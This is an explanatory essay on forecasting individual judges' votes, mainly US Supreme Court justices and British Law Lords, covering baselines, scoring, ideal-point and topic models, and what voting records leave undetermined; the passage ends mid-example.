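# Can a model stand in for one person's judgment? Evidence from predicting judges

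## What it means to stand in for someone, and why judges are the test case

Judicial prediction means forecasting how a judge or court will decide a case. Lawyers do this as part of their job when they advise clients on whether to sue or settle. Scholars have studied judges' votes with numerical methods since the 1940s and 1950s, and in recent years some have turned to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Much of this work concerns the United States Supreme Court, whose nine justices hold office for life and vote individually on the cases they hear.

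The same work bears on the wider question of whether a model can stand in for a particular person. A stand-in is a model whose output takes the place of a named person's own decision. For example, a program might be given Justice Clarence Thomas's whole record, including his votes since 1991, his opinions and his questions to lawyers from the bench, and be used to cast his next vote. The question comes up whenever somebody has to decide for a person who is absent or cannot speak, and answers to it are easiest to test on judges.

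The claim that a model could stand in for a justice may mean any of three things. It may mean only that the model predicts the justice's votes in new cases more reliably than some crude rule would, which anyone can check by waiting for the decisions. It may mean that the model has captured the values behind the votes, so that its votes would still match the justice's, and for the same reasons, in cases unlike any before. Or it may mean that the model is entitled to decide, and that the parties to the case would have to accept its vote as they accept the justice's.

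Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next. In *Measuring Political Preferences*, Epstein, Martin and Quinn (2023) warn against the circular reasoning of calling a judge conservative because of her conservative votes and then using that label to explain the same votes. Researchers who do this learn only that "Judge X's votes predict her votes". That may be enough for forecasting, but it tells us little about what the judge cares about. It is even weaker evidence that the forecaster is entitled to decide for her. A law clerk who has worked beside a justice for a year may be able to predict the justice's votes well, but nobody concludes that the clerk is entitled to cast them, even on Oliver Wendell Holmes's theory that law is nothing more than a prophecy of what courts will do.

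### What a justice's record holds

A justice's record consists mainly of votes. The Court mostly reviews the judgments of lower courts, and a justice votes to affirm a judgment, which leaves it standing, or to reverse it. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz 2026) follows earlier forecasters in reducing every vote to one of these two. The number of votes varies greatly with length of service. *Provisional Data Report on the 2024 Term* (Epstein, Martin and Nelson 2025) counts 1,396 votes by Thomas in argued cases that divided the Court, 740 by Chief Justice John Roberts, 158 by Amy Coney Barrett and 90 by Ketanji Brown Jackson, the newest member.

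Justices also give their reasons in writing. A justice may write the opinion of the Court, a dissent, or a concurrence, which accepts the result but adds to the majority's reasoning or departs from it. For the term that began in October 2024, *The Statistics* (2025), the Harvard Law Review's annual tables on the Court, lists 146 opinions in 58 cases, including 47 concurrences and 43 dissents. Thomas wrote 29 of the 146 opinions, about 454 pages, and Roberts wrote six, or 93 pages. A model that learns from a justice's prose therefore has about five times as much text from Thomas as from Roberts for that term.

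Opinions also show disagreements that votes alone leave out. In six of the 58 cases, a table of votes shows a unanimous decision because all the justices agreed on who should win, but at least one of them did not fully join the Court's reasoning.

Oral argument, the public hearing at which the justices question the lawyers for each side, provides less direct evidence. Stiglitz extracts from the transcripts how often each justice spoke, which side received the hostile questions, and who interrupted whom. These signals can mislead. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, describes *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police access to cellphone-location records. After the hearing, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to side with the police. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was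 a search under the Fourth Amendment, which the police side had disputed.

Few courts publish this much about their individual members. The European Court of Justice, for example, issues no dissents, so outsiders can't tell how each judge voted. The US Supreme Court is also useful for studying individuals rather than institutions. Its nine justices answer the same question from the same case documents, so when two of them differ, the difference can't come from the case.

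But the record is incomplete. On emergency applications, which ask the Court to block or allow something while a lawsuit continues, the justices need not disclose their votes. Davis (2026), in *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, explains that the split stays unknown unless four of them make their disagreement public. These applications are no longer a minor part of the Court's work. Davis counts 55 substantive ones in the 2024-25 term, excluding death-penalty cases and refilings, and only 31 percent of those in the analysis came with written opinions. The Court also sometimes overturns a lower court in an unsigned opinion without full briefing or a hearing. Vladeck, in *Bonus 232*, counted eight such rulings in the October 2025 term by June 2026, compared with two in the whole previous term. When forecasters speak of a justice's record, they nearly always mean the argued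 cases, which leaves out some of the most consequential recent decisions.

Most researchers use the Supreme Court Database, which Harold Spaeth of Michigan State University started in the 1980s, instead of reading the cases themselves. According to its *Online Codebook*, the database now covers the Court's decisions from the first in 1791 to the latest and describes each case by sixty variables, including the issue, the legal provision and whether the result was liberal or conservative. According to its *2023 Release 01* (2023), the data come in two main forms. One has a row for each dispute and omits individual votes, and the other has a row for each justice in each dispute.

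The entries in those sixty columns depend on human judgment. Spaeth wrote many of the coding rules without an existing convention to follow, and warns users that errors, "actual or debatable", remain likely. Old cases about ships captured at sea, for instance, appear under whichever of today's Court categories seemed closest. The field could hardly exist without the database, and these limits don't make it unsound. But a model trained on it learns a justice's behaviour through Spaeth's categories, which may omit distinctions that mattered to the justice.

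### A court that picks its cases

The Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases. In the October 2024 term, it granted full review to 68 of the 4,021 petitions it considered, or 1.7 percent, according to *The Statistics*. It granted 4.7 percent of the petitions from people who paid the filing fee and 0.2 percent of those from people too poor to pay, who filed most of the petitions.

The remaining docket is small. The U.S. Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025) lists 73 cases argued in that term and 56 signed opinions, some of which decided several cases at once. The following term was similar, with 56 signed decisions and 495 individual votes in Feldman's count. Epstein and colleagues put the average at 149 argued decisions a term in the late 1930s and 131 in the 1970s and early 1980s, but only 58 over the ten terms to 2024. A justice appointed today therefore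 leaves a yearly record less than half the size of that left by a justice who sat under Chief Justice Warren Burger.

Selection also affects which kinds of cases are in the sample. Parties tend to settle when the answer is plain, and the Court has little reason to take up a dispute that the lower courts have already resolved correctly. Stiglitz notes that the remaining cases often involve a conflict between valid legal arguments, such as one based on a precedent and another based on a statute, and that the Court's job is to resolve it. These are probably the least predictable cases in the legal system. A model could therefore score modestly on them even if a justice is highly predictable on ordinary business, where nobody collects the justice's vote.

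However, hard cases do not always divide the Court. Epstein and colleagues find no dissent in 43 percent of the argued decisions of the 2024 term. In those cases, a forecaster who correctly predicts the outcome can get all nine votes right without distinguishing among the justices.

### How to score a forecast

Vote-level accuracy is the share of individual justices' votes that a forecast gets right, and case-level accuracy is the share of cases in which it gets the Court's overall decision right. A forecast can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the Court reverses 5–4 and the forecast gets only one vote wrong, that of a justice in the majority, it has eight of nine votes right but the wrong outcome. A forecast of 5–4 for reversal in a case the Court reverses 9–0 gets four votes wrong but the outcome right. When a model is meant to stand in for one person, only that person's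 votes matter. Each justice casts only about 56 a year, so if a model gets 75 percent of them right, chance alone puts a margin of roughly eleven points on either side of that figure.

A forecast also has to be made without knowing the outcome. According to the project page of a forecasting contest hosted by Washington University in St. Louis, scholars long argued about the Court almost entirely in retrospect, fitting explanations to published decisions. The contest's organisers instead predicted each argued case of the 2002 term before it was decided. Rather than wait for new decisions, researchers usually use a held-out term, a court year that they keep out of the model's training data and use only to test it. Stiglitz trains on the terms from 2010 to 2023 and tests on 2024.

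Testing a model on a random tenth of the cases, as researchers in many other fields would, leaks information here because cases from the same term share a political climate and a mood among the justices. A model trained on most of a term's cases has already learned how that term went. The changes between terms can be large. According to Epstein and colleagues, Thomas and Elena Kagan agreed in 13 percent of divided cases in the 2023 term and 42 percent in the 2024 term. A model trained on a random selection of the 2024 cases could learn that the two were agreeing more often and use that to predict the rest, but nobody making predictions in October 2024 had that information.

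The date of a decision can also give a model information about the outcome, because a divided Court may take longer to decide. Stiglitz leaves the date out for this reason, though some earlier studies used it.

Accuracy treats a confident call and a coin-flip alike, but anyone using a model as a stand-in would want to know when to hand the question back to a human. Calibration is how closely the model's stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose a model gives each of ten votes a 70 percent chance of being a vote to reverse. It is well calibrated at that level if seven of them are, and overconfident by 20 points if only five are. Stiglitz summarizes calibration with the expected calibration error, where lower is better. He sorts the predictions into ten bands by stated probability, measures the gap between stated probability and actual frequency in each band, and averages the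 gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without looking at the cases, by giving every vote a 65 percent chance of reversal in a term when 65 percent of votes are to reverse. Those forecasts are useless for telling one vote from another. The Brier score partly corrects for this by rewarding forecasters for moving towards certainty in the right places. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for reverse, 0 for affirm), averaged over all votes, so zero is perfect. In that term, a forecaster who always said 65 percent would score about 0.23, and one who always said reversal was certain would score 0.35.

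### The rule that always answers "reverse"

Any score needs a baseline, which is the accuracy of a simple rule that uses no information about the person. For the Supreme Court, the natural rule is to predict "reverse" every time. On Stiglitz's figures for the October 2024 term, this rule is right on 328 of 501 votes (65 percent) and 41 of 56 cases (73 percent).

The Supreme Court tends to reverse because of how cases reach it. Four justices must vote to grant review, and those who think the lower court was right will seldom want to use a place on the docket to say so. The appeals courts one level down tend to affirm, since every loser may appeal and most of them lost for good reason. Lat's *Even Superstar Supreme Court Litigators Can't Win Them All* discusses a study that draws this contrast. Because courts get their cases in different ways, a baseline for one can't be assumed to hold for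 another.

The reversal rate also varies over time for the same court. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* gives an average of 71.4 percent since 2007 and 74.6 percent for the 2024 term, and *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* (Overley, 2026) reports that the justices found fault with the circuit courts less often in the following term. The rate also depends heavily on what counts as a reversal. Of the 59 dispositions in *The Statistics* for the 2024 term, 31 were reversals, 15 were affirmances, and 13 were vacated judgments, which the Court set aside, commonly so that the lower court could look again. Always predicting reversal is right three times in four if vacated judgments count as reversals, as is usual, but barely more than half the time if they are counted separately.

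An accuracy of 70 percent, quoted alone, is thus close to meaningless. When Stiglitz re-ran two older statistical models on the 2024 term, each got 68 percent of the votes, three points better than the rule, and one of them got 72 percent of the cases, a point worse. (A language model that Stiglitz trained on the Court's filings did beat the rule on both counts.)

One remedy is to score the two kinds of vote separately. For votes to affirm, precision is the share of a model's "affirm" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual votes to affirm that the model correctly predicts. The F1 score is an average of the two that stays low if either is low. The always-reverse rule misses all 173 votes to affirm, so its F1 score is zero for affirmances and about 0.79 for reversals. The average of 0.40 describes the rule better than its 65 percent accuracy does.

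The rule's biggest flaw as a stand-in is that it gives Jackson and Thomas the same vote in every case. Epstein and colleagues found that the two were on the same side in 19 percent of the divided cases of the 2024 term.

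## Reducing a judge's votes to a position on a scale

To improve on a rule that predicts the same vote for every justice, a forecaster needs to know how the justices differ. The oldest method is to count how often each pair of justices votes together. The political scientist C. Herman Pritchett, whom Epstein and colleagues call the founder of the study of judicial behaviour, did this for the Supreme Court of the 1930s and 1940s in *The Roosevelt Court* (1948). If two justices take the same side in nine out of ten divided cases, and both seldom side with a third, the first two can be placed close together on a line and the third further away. Scholars and commentators have arranged justices on such lines ever since, usually with liberals on the left and conservatives on the right.

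*New Measurement Technologies* (Ho and Morse, 2017) recounts Justice Robert Jackson's private reaction to a later book of Pritchett's. Jackson thought it "rather naive" to call a judge liberal for voting for the defendant and conservative for voting against. His complaint has some force, because somebody has to decide which outcome of a case is the liberal one, and a judge may vote for reasons that have nothing to do with sympathy for the winner.

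### Scores from newspaper editorials

To explain a justice's votes by the justice's politics, a researcher needs evidence of those politics from outside the votes. In 1989, Jeffrey Segal and Albert Cover used newspaper editorials published between a justice's nomination and confirmation. Epstein, Martin and colleagues describe the procedure in *Ideology and the Study of Judicial Behavior*. Students classified each paragraph as liberal, moderate, conservative or not applicable. A paragraph counted as liberal if, for example, it credited the nominee with support for criminal defendants, for women and racial minorities in equality cases, or for individuals against the government in privacy cases.

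To get a nominee's score, Segal and Cover subtracted the number of conservative paragraphs from the number of liberal ones and divided by the total, excluding inapplicable paragraphs. With six liberal paragraphs, two moderate and two conservative, the result is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. This fraction runs from −1 to 1, while the published scale runs from 0 (unanimously conservative) to 1 (unanimously liberal), so 0.4 becomes 0.7.

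William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall score 1 on this scale, and Antonin Scalia scores 0. For justices who joined the Court from 1953 on, the correlation between the score and the share of liberal votes is 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. That is a strong result for a measure that uses no votes, but it concerns averages. The scores help predict whether one justice will side with defendants more often than another, but they are little help in predicting which defendants a justice will side with.

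The scores also work less well on subjects that editorial writers tend to ignore. Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, report correlations of about 0.6 with votes on civil rights and civil liberties, but only 0.43 in economic cases and 0.33 in cases about the division of power between the national government and the states. And because a score is fixed at confirmation, it can't reflect later changes in a justice's views, such as Harry Blackmun's move from the Court's right to its left.

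### The attitudinal model

Segal and Harold Spaeth, who started the Supreme Court Database, later proposed in a book that political differences directly cause the justices' votes. Under their attitudinal model (1993), a justice votes only by comparing the facts of a case with his or her own policy attitudes. On this account, Scalia voted as he did because he was extremely conservative, and Marshall because he was extremely liberal. If the model is right, a stand-in for a justice needs only the justice's attitudes and the facts of the case. It could treat the written opinions as arguments for a conclusion the justice had already reached.

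Some of Spaeth's best-known evidence concerns Felix Frankfurter, who had a reputation for judicial restraint, the view that judges should seldom overturn the decisions of elected lawmakers. In the first seven terms of the Court under Chief Justice Earl Warren, Frankfurter voted to strike down 9 percent of state regulations of labour and 69 percent of state regulations of business. Predictions based on his professed philosophy would have been wrong in most of the business cases. The contrast isn't conclusive, since the business regulations may have been legally weaker, but it is hard to reconcile with restraint as a general rule.

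Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Revisiting the Supreme Court and the Attitudinal Model* points out that the attitudinal model covers only the Supreme Court's votes on the merits, in cases that reached the Court because the law was unclear. The Supreme Court can reverse the decisions of federal appeals judges. For these judges, the correlation between ideology and votes is only 0.39, according to Epstein and colleagues, who add that errors in measuring the judges' ideology may make it look weaker than it is. Other political scientists agree that justices pursue policy goals but think they do so strategically, considering what Congress, the president and their colleagues are likely to do.

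### From a preference to a probability

Martin and Quinn turned the idea that justices vote according to their preferences into a statistical model that estimates those preferences from votes alone. They assume that policies lie along a line. In each case, affirming the lower court leaves policy at one point on the line, *a*, and reversing moves it to another, *r*. Each justice has a favourite point, called the ideal point and written θ (theta). A justice's dislike of an outcome grows with the square of its distance from θ.

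The advantage of reversing over affirming is then (θ − *a*)² − (θ − *r*)². When one multiplies this out, the θ² terms cancel and leave (*a*² − *r*²) + 2(*r* − *a*)θ. The first part depends only on the case, and the model calls it α (alpha). The number that multiplies θ, 2(*r* − *a*), also depends only on the case, and the model calls it β (beta). Martin and Quinn add a random term, drawn from a standard bell curve, for everything else that might sway the justice. The justice votes to reverse if the total is above zero, so that

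P(justice *j* votes to reverse in case *k*) = Φ(α_k + β_k θ_j).

Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 0.5, large positive numbers give values near 1, and large negative numbers give values near 0.

Suppose affirming would put policy at −0.45 and reversing would put it at 0.05. Then α is 0.2 and β is 1. For a justice whose ideal point is −1, the sum is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the chance of a vote to reverse is about 0.21. The chance is 0.58 for a justice at 0 and 0.96 for a justice at 1.5. A justice at −0.2, halfway between the two policies, is equally likely to vote either way. Statisticians call this midpoint the cutpoint, and it is always at −α/β.

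The table keeps α at 0.2 and changes β.

| β | Justice at −1 | Justice at 0 | Justice at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.10 |

A negative β means that justices on the left of the scale are more likely to vote to reverse than those on the right, as might happen when the lower court has ruled against a criminal defendant. The model estimates the sign from how the justices divide, which answers part of Jackson's complaint because nobody has to label each outcome liberal or conservative.

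When β is close to zero, the ideal point makes hardly any difference to the vote. This happens when the justices divide in a way that doesn't follow the scale. In *Measuring Political Preferences*, Epstein and colleagues give an example from the 2021 term. A 6–3 decision with the three liberal justices in dissent would fit the scale well, but one with Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Clarence Thomas in dissent would not, because Sotomayor sits near one end and Thomas near the other. In such a case, a stand-in given only a justice's ideal point would be close to guessing.

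### Estimating positions that can move

Earlier models of this kind gave each person a single position. Martin and Quinn let a justice's ideal point move from one term to the next as a random walk, which means that each term's position equals the previous term's plus a random step. The researcher chooses the typical size of the step. If it is zero, the justice stays in one place for a whole career. If it is very large, the votes of 1974 don't help to estimate the justice's position in 1975. Martin and Quinn set the variance of the step to 0.1 for almost every justice, so they expected a justice to move less than about 0.6 in 19 terms out of 20. They held William O. Douglas to much smaller steps, because he heard few cases in his last years and was so far from the other justices that the votes gave little information about his exact position.

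Nobody can observe α, β or θ, so all three have to come from the votes. Martin and Quinn used the divided cases from the 1953 to 1999 terms, in which 29 justices took part. They left out unanimous cases, which contain no information about how the justices differ. Their method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from rough guesses and improves them by drawing random values over and over, in three steps:

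1. For each vote, draw a number for how strongly the justice leaned towards reversing. It comes from a bell curve centred on α + βθ, and has to be positive if the justice voted to reverse and negative if the justice voted to affirm.
2. Treat these leanings and the current ideal points as known, and draw a new α and β for each case, much as in an ordinary regression.
3. Treat the leanings and the new case values as known, and draw a new path of ideal points for each justice across all of that justice's terms.

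Martin and Quinn discarded the first 20,000 rounds and kept the next 200,000, which took a computer of the time more than six days. A justice's score for a term is the average of the justice's draws for that term, and the spread of the draws shows how uncertain the score is.

The votes alone can't determine which end of the scale is liberal, because reversing the sign of every θ and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Martin and Quinn therefore set the direction themselves by giving nine justices starting positions that matched their reputations, such as −3 for Douglas and 2 for William Rehnquist. The votes still determine most of the ordering along the scale.

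The model correctly classified 76 percent of the votes, compared with 74 percent for a version with fixed ideal points and 63 percent for always predicting reversal. The model had already used the same votes to estimate its numbers, so these classifications are not forecasts. It also fits two numbers to every case, and a case has at most nine votes, so each vote helps determine its own classification.

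The model can't forecast a new case, because it has no α or β for the case until the justices have voted, and an ideal point gives no probability without them. In *More than Politics*, Iaryczower and Katz call this an important limitation of such models. To use the scores, a forecaster has to place the case on the scale before the vote, using other information such as its subject or the direction of the lower court's ruling.

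### What the score measures

The project's website, Martin-Quinn Scores, now provides estimates for every justice from the 1937 through 2024 terms and describes them as measures of judicial ideology. Legalytics' *Measuring the Justices* calls them the most widely accepted academic measure of ideology on the Court.

In *How Not to Lie with Judicial Votes*, Ho and Quinn (2010) are more careful, although Quinn co-created the scores. They present the scores as summaries of differences in how justices vote, and say these can be useful even to a reader who doubts the theory of ideal policies from which the formula comes. Calling the scores "ideology" needs a separate argument, because the model's only input is a table of who voted which way. If the justices divided mainly over how far courts should defer to lawmakers, the same procedure would arrange them from most to least deferential, and nothing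 in the output would show that the scale wasn't political. Ho and Morse add that θ could just as well capture differences in legal philosophy as in policy.

Martin and Quinn acknowledge in a footnote that their estimates summarize observed behaviour. If justices sometimes vote strategically, the scores describe the positions they act on, which may differ from the ones they hold. Justices can also cast the same vote for opposite reasons, and a single scale may hide disagreements that vary by issue.

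A score also can't explain the votes it comes from, because that would be circular. To study votes on free speech, for example, the standard fix is to remove the free-speech cases, estimate the scores from the rest, and see whether they predict the votes left out. Epstein and colleagues point out in *Ideology and the Study of Judicial Behavior* that this solves only half of the problem. If the scores do predict those votes, the researcher learns that whatever influences the justice's other votes also influences the votes on free speech, but not whether that influence is ideology.

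Ho and Quinn also warn against reading the gaps between scores as amounts of difference between judges. Two judges far from the cutpoint on the same side can have very different scores and still vote almost identically. In Martin and Quinn's version with fixed positions, Douglas is at −6.7, Marshall at −2.0, Blackmun at about 0 and Anthony Kennedy at 1.3. The gap between Douglas and Marshall is more than three times as wide as the gap between Blackmun and Kennedy. Yet in the example case above, with α at 0.2 and β at 1, the chance of a vote to reverse is practically zero for Douglas and 3 percent for Marshall, but 56 percent for Blackmun and 94 percent for Kennedy.

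Comparisons over time are also risky because a score locates a justice only in relation to colleagues. Ho and Morse show this with Jackson, who spent a year away from the Court as chief US prosecutor at the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders. They fitted the model to 138 cases on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. When they kept the justices' positions almost fixed but allowed Jackson a separate one after Nuremberg, he seemed to have moved to the left. The change seemed to come instead from Frankfurter and Stanley Reed, who had moved in opposite directions, when the model let everyone move. Ho and Morse conclude that choosing between the two accounts requires evidence from outside the votes.

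Even so, *What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?* finds that Martin–Quinn scores predict Supreme Court votes noticeably better than Segal–Cover scores, which in turn do much better than the party of the president who appointed the justice. According to the same article, a judge's behaviour may have both ideological and non-ideological explanations. A score can therefore be the best available predictor of a justice's votes even if we don't know why it works.

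### The British Law Lords

Until 2009, the highest court in Britain was a committee of the House of Lords. Its judges, the Law Lords, normally sat in panels of five. In *The Decisions and Ideal Points of British Law Lords*, Hanretty (2012) fitted a model that placed 59 of these judges along a single line, using their 1,592 votes in 318 divided cases from 1969 to 2009. Its formula was essentially Martin and Quinn's, except that it gave the probability of voting with the majority and kept each judge's position fixed for the whole period.

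The model classified 71.7 percent of the votes correctly, compared with 69.5 percent for a rule that every judge votes with the majority. This rule is harder to beat than "always reverse" because it uses the outcome of each case, so the two-point gain isn't directly comparable with the 13-point gain in the American study. But two points is still a tiny gain for a model that needs a position for every judge and two more numbers for every case.

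The values of β cast more doubt on a political reading of the scale. In Hanretty's version, a positive β means that judges towards the right of the scale were more likely to be in the majority. If the scale were political, β should be positive in cases with conservative outcomes and negative in cases with liberal ones. β was positive in every case, although the two kinds of outcome were about equally common.

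Hanretty concludes that the scale measured willingness to dissent. Judges' positions had a correlation of −0.83 with how often they dissented, and only −0.29 with how often they voted for the liberal side. The ranking still looked political. Of 14 judges with a conservative reputation or a past in Conservative politics, nine were to the right of the middle judge, and Labour's appointees tended to be further left than the Conservatives'. Hanretty suggests that the parties had appointed judges from different backgrounds, and that judges from some backgrounds were readier to dissent. Scottish judges clustered at the end of the scale where dissent was rare. Scholars often defend the American scores by pointing out that the order of the justices matches their reputations, but Hanretty's finding suggests that a ranking can roughly match reputations without measuring political views.

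Two things may explain why the method fared worse in Britain. For most of the period, Parliament could overrule the Law Lords by a simple majority, so a judge with political aims had little to gain. Some judges also dropped their objections to keep a decision unanimous, whereas the model assumes that each judge votes independently. Hanretty leaves open whether the UK Supreme Court, which replaced the Law Lords, will divide more politically.

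Researchers have also found clear scales in other courts, but with a different meaning. Epstein and colleagues cite studies in which judges divided mainly over deference to the government in Norway, the proper scope of constitutional remedies in Estonia, and judicial activism and restraint at the European Court of Human Rights. The formula is the same each time, and researchers need to know the court to say what its scale represents.

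Iaryczower and Katz objected that a rule about joining the majority reveals little about how British judges behave, and they proposed a richer model to replace the scale. In their model, each judge forms an imperfect view of what the law requires and votes against his or her own leaning only if the legal case is strong enough. Judges differ both in their leanings and in how accurately they read the law. On 184 divided cases from 1969 to 2002, this model classified 70 percent of the votes correctly, compared with 66 percent for the one-line model. The improvement is modest, and both models were fitted to the same votes they classified. But the richer model includes legal ability, which a left–right scale can't represent because being better at solving legal problems doesn't place a judge further to the left or right.

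## What a voting record leaves undetermined

On the same British votes, Iaryczower and Katz's model and the simpler one-line model scored within four points of each other but explain a judge's votes differently. This is a mild case of underdetermination, in which several sets of values fit the same record of decisions equally well. A model can match every vote a judge has cast and still be wrong about what the judge cares about. Nobody will notice the error until a case arises in which the rival sets of values call for different votes.

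### What the vote was about

A table of votes shows who sided with whom, but not what they were voting about. Lauderdale and Clark (2014), in *Scaling Politically Meaningful Dimensions Using Texts and Votes*, compare the problem to an exam. The SAT, an American university entrance test, has separate maths and verbal sections because its designers know what each question tests. Researchers who estimate ideal points from votes alone are like someone who can see which exam answers were right or wrong, but not the questions.

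Adding a second scale to the model is of limited help, because the votes don't establish what that scale measures. *Computational geometry and the U.S. Supreme Court* (2018) reports one interpretation, that the second scale roughly separates legalists, who decide by rules, from pragmatists, who give more weight to consequences. *Spatial analysis of U.S. Supreme Court 5-to-4 decisions* (2018) treats the meaning of every scale after the first as a question for research.

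Lauderdale and Clark took the missing information from the Court's opinions. Their method has three steps:

1. A topic model sorts the vocabulary of all the opinions into topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. It then estimates what share of each case's text belongs to each topic. The majority opinion in a 2012 case about strip searches in jails, for example, uses "jail" 50 times, "search" 45 times and "detainee" 37 times, which puts it close to other opinions about searches and prisoners.
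2. Each justice gets a separate ideal point for every topic. For a given case, the model averages these positions, weighting each by the topic's share of the text.
3. The average takes the place of the single ideal point in a formula like Martin and Quinn's.

The probability of a given vote is Φ(α_k + β_k Σ_d λ_kd θ_jd), where λ_kd is the share of case *k*'s text on topic *d* and θ_jd is justice *j*'s position on that topic.

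Suppose one justice is at −1 on police searches and 1 on business regulation, and another is at 1 on searches and −1 on regulation. Both average zero, so a model with one scale might put them in the same place. In a case that is 35 percent about searches and 65 percent about regulation, the first justice's weighted position is −0.35 + 0.65 = 0.3, and the second's is −0.3. With α at 0 and β at 1, their chances of casting the vote in question are 62 and 38 percent. In a case entirely about regulation, they are 84 and 16 percent.

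Lauderdale and Clark fitted the model to 4,321 divided decisions from 1949 to 2006, trying between one and 40 topics. Versions with 20 to 30 topics scored best on a measure of fit that penalizes complexity, and they used 24. Their topics also predicted votes better than the issue categories in Spaeth's database, even when they used only 13 topics to match the number of Spaeth's categories. Part of the gain came from letting a case belong to several topics.

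A judge's position can differ enough between topics to matter for a stand-in. Anthony Kennedy and Sandra Day O'Connor were both near the middle of the Court in the 1990s and early 2000s. Lauderdale and Clark place O'Connor to Kennedy's left on about six topics, including abortion, and to his right on about four, including patents. After the more conservative Samuel Alito replaced O'Connor, liberal outcomes fell from 5 of 12 to 3 of 12 in death-penalty cases but rose from 12 of 18 to 8 of 10 in patent and copyright cases. Those numbers are small, and the Court got a new chief justice at about the same time, but the pattern fits the topic estimates, and a stand-in based only on O'Connor's overall position would not have predicted it.

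There is no true number of topics. Lauderdale and Clark call ideal points "useful fictions", and the topic model produces slightly different topics each time they run it. The method also assumes that all the justices in a case weigh its topics in the same proportions, which Lauderdale and Clark admit may be wrong. A topic's share of the text need not match its importance to the decision, and two justices may disagree about what a case is mainly about. If the weights could differ, a justice with a moderate view on searches who cared a lot about them could vote the same way as one with an extreme view who cared less.

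Another restriction rules out any case in which conservatism on one topic and liberalism on another both make the same vote more likely. Such cases are possible, and they would help show how a justice handles conflicting commitments.

The Court's opinion also can't be used for forecasting, because it doesn't exist until the case is over. *The Utility of Text* (2014) notes that a researcher can estimate a case's topics from the parties' briefs or the appeals court's opinion instead.

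### The same vote for opposite reasons

Judges who agree on what a case is about can cast the same vote and still hold different views. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the Court had to decide how much a man convicted of possessing images of child abuse owed to one of the victims. Doyle Paroline had two images of a woman known in court as Amy, and thousands of other people also had images of her. Her lawyers wanted Paroline to pay for all her losses, nearly $3.4 million.

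According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2014), Kennedy wrote for a majority of five that Paroline must pay an amount that reflected his part in the harm. John Roberts, joined by Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, would have awarded nothing, because Congress had provided no way to work out each offender's share. Sonia Sotomayor would have awarded the full amount. The New York Times reported that Sotomayor criticized Roberts's position for leaving a victim with nothing because too many people had harmed her. A table that records only who joined the majority puts Roberts and Sotomayor on the same side.

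A standard ideal-point model can't represent this pattern as a political disagreement. Its formula makes the chance of a given vote either rise or fall all the way along the scale, so the two ends can't both be likely to oppose the middle. The estimate of β therefore ends up near zero, as in the earlier example of Sotomayor and Thomas dissenting together.

*Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) uses an unfolding model, in which the chance of joining the majority peaks at one point on the scale and falls on both sides. Psychologists developed this type of model for surveys. For example, people may say they are not satisfied with the current enforcement of immigration law because they find it too strict or because they find it too lax. The model therefore starts with four hidden responses: disagreeing from the left, agreeing from the left, agreeing from the right and disagreeing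 from the right. It then adds the probabilities of the two ways of agreeing, and those of the two ways of disagreeing, because the observer sees only "agree" or "disagree".

For a vote, let *d* be the justice's distance from the peak, negative to the left and positive to the right. With the settings that Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use to illustrate the four hidden responses, their relative weights are 1, e^(*d*+1), e^(2*d*+1) and e^(3*d*), in the order above. The chance of joining the majority is the two middle weights divided by all four:

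P(join) = (e^(*d*+1) + e^(2*d*+1)) / (1 + e^(*d*+1) + e^(2*d*+1) + e^(3*d*)).

This gives 0.73 at the peak, 0.57 one unit away in either direction, 0.29 at two units and 0.12 at three. In a case that splits the Court neatly into left and right, the model can put the peak beyond the last justice on one side. All nine justices are then on the same side of the peak, where the curve looks much like the standard one.

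Duck-Mayr and Montgomery applied the model to the 203 divided cases between Elena Kagan's arrival in 2010 and Scalia's death in 2016. In a working version of the article, they report that in 24.6 percent of the cases, the justices at the two ends of the Martin–Quinn ordering voted together against at least one justice between them.

Despite this, the unfolding model classified only slightly more votes correctly than Martin and Quinn's, 87.4 percent compared with 86.7 percent. The difference is about 11 votes in 1,800, and both models had been fitted to the same votes. Accuracy barely distinguishes a model that can treat Roberts and Sotomayor as opponents in *Paroline* from one that can't.

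One also has to read the opinions, not just count the votes, to tell whether dissenters at the two extremes had opposite reasons. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's main example is *Comptroller of the Treasury of Maryland v. Wynne* (2015), in which the majority struck down a state tax for discriminating against interstate commerce, relying on a doctrine that judges had inferred from the Constitution. Scalia and Thomas dissented because they thought the doctrine didn't exist. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Kagan, accepted the doctrine but thought it allowed Maryland's tax. The unfolding model places the majority in the middle, with dissenters to its left and right. But both groups of dissenters wanted the doctrine to bind the states less than the majority did, so on that question they were on the same side of the majority. In *Paroline*, the dissenters' answers were at opposite ends, with the majority's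 in between.

Shapes other than a straight line can fit the same votes. *Dynamic Factor Models for Binary Data in Circular Spaces* (2023) places the justices on a circle, where the far left and the far right can be neighbours. For justices near the point where the two meet, a small change in position can move them from one end of the ranking to the other, and the labels "liberal" and "conservative" no longer fit some of them.

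### Two rules that agree in 38 of 40 cases

Only a small part of a long voting record may bear on a judge's values. Suppose a judge has decided 40 criminal cases, and we want to know whether the judge sides with the prosecution or reads statutes literally. In 38 of the cases, the literal reading favoured the prosecution, so both rules called for the same vote. Suppose also that, whichever rule is right, the judge departs from it 10 percent of the time.

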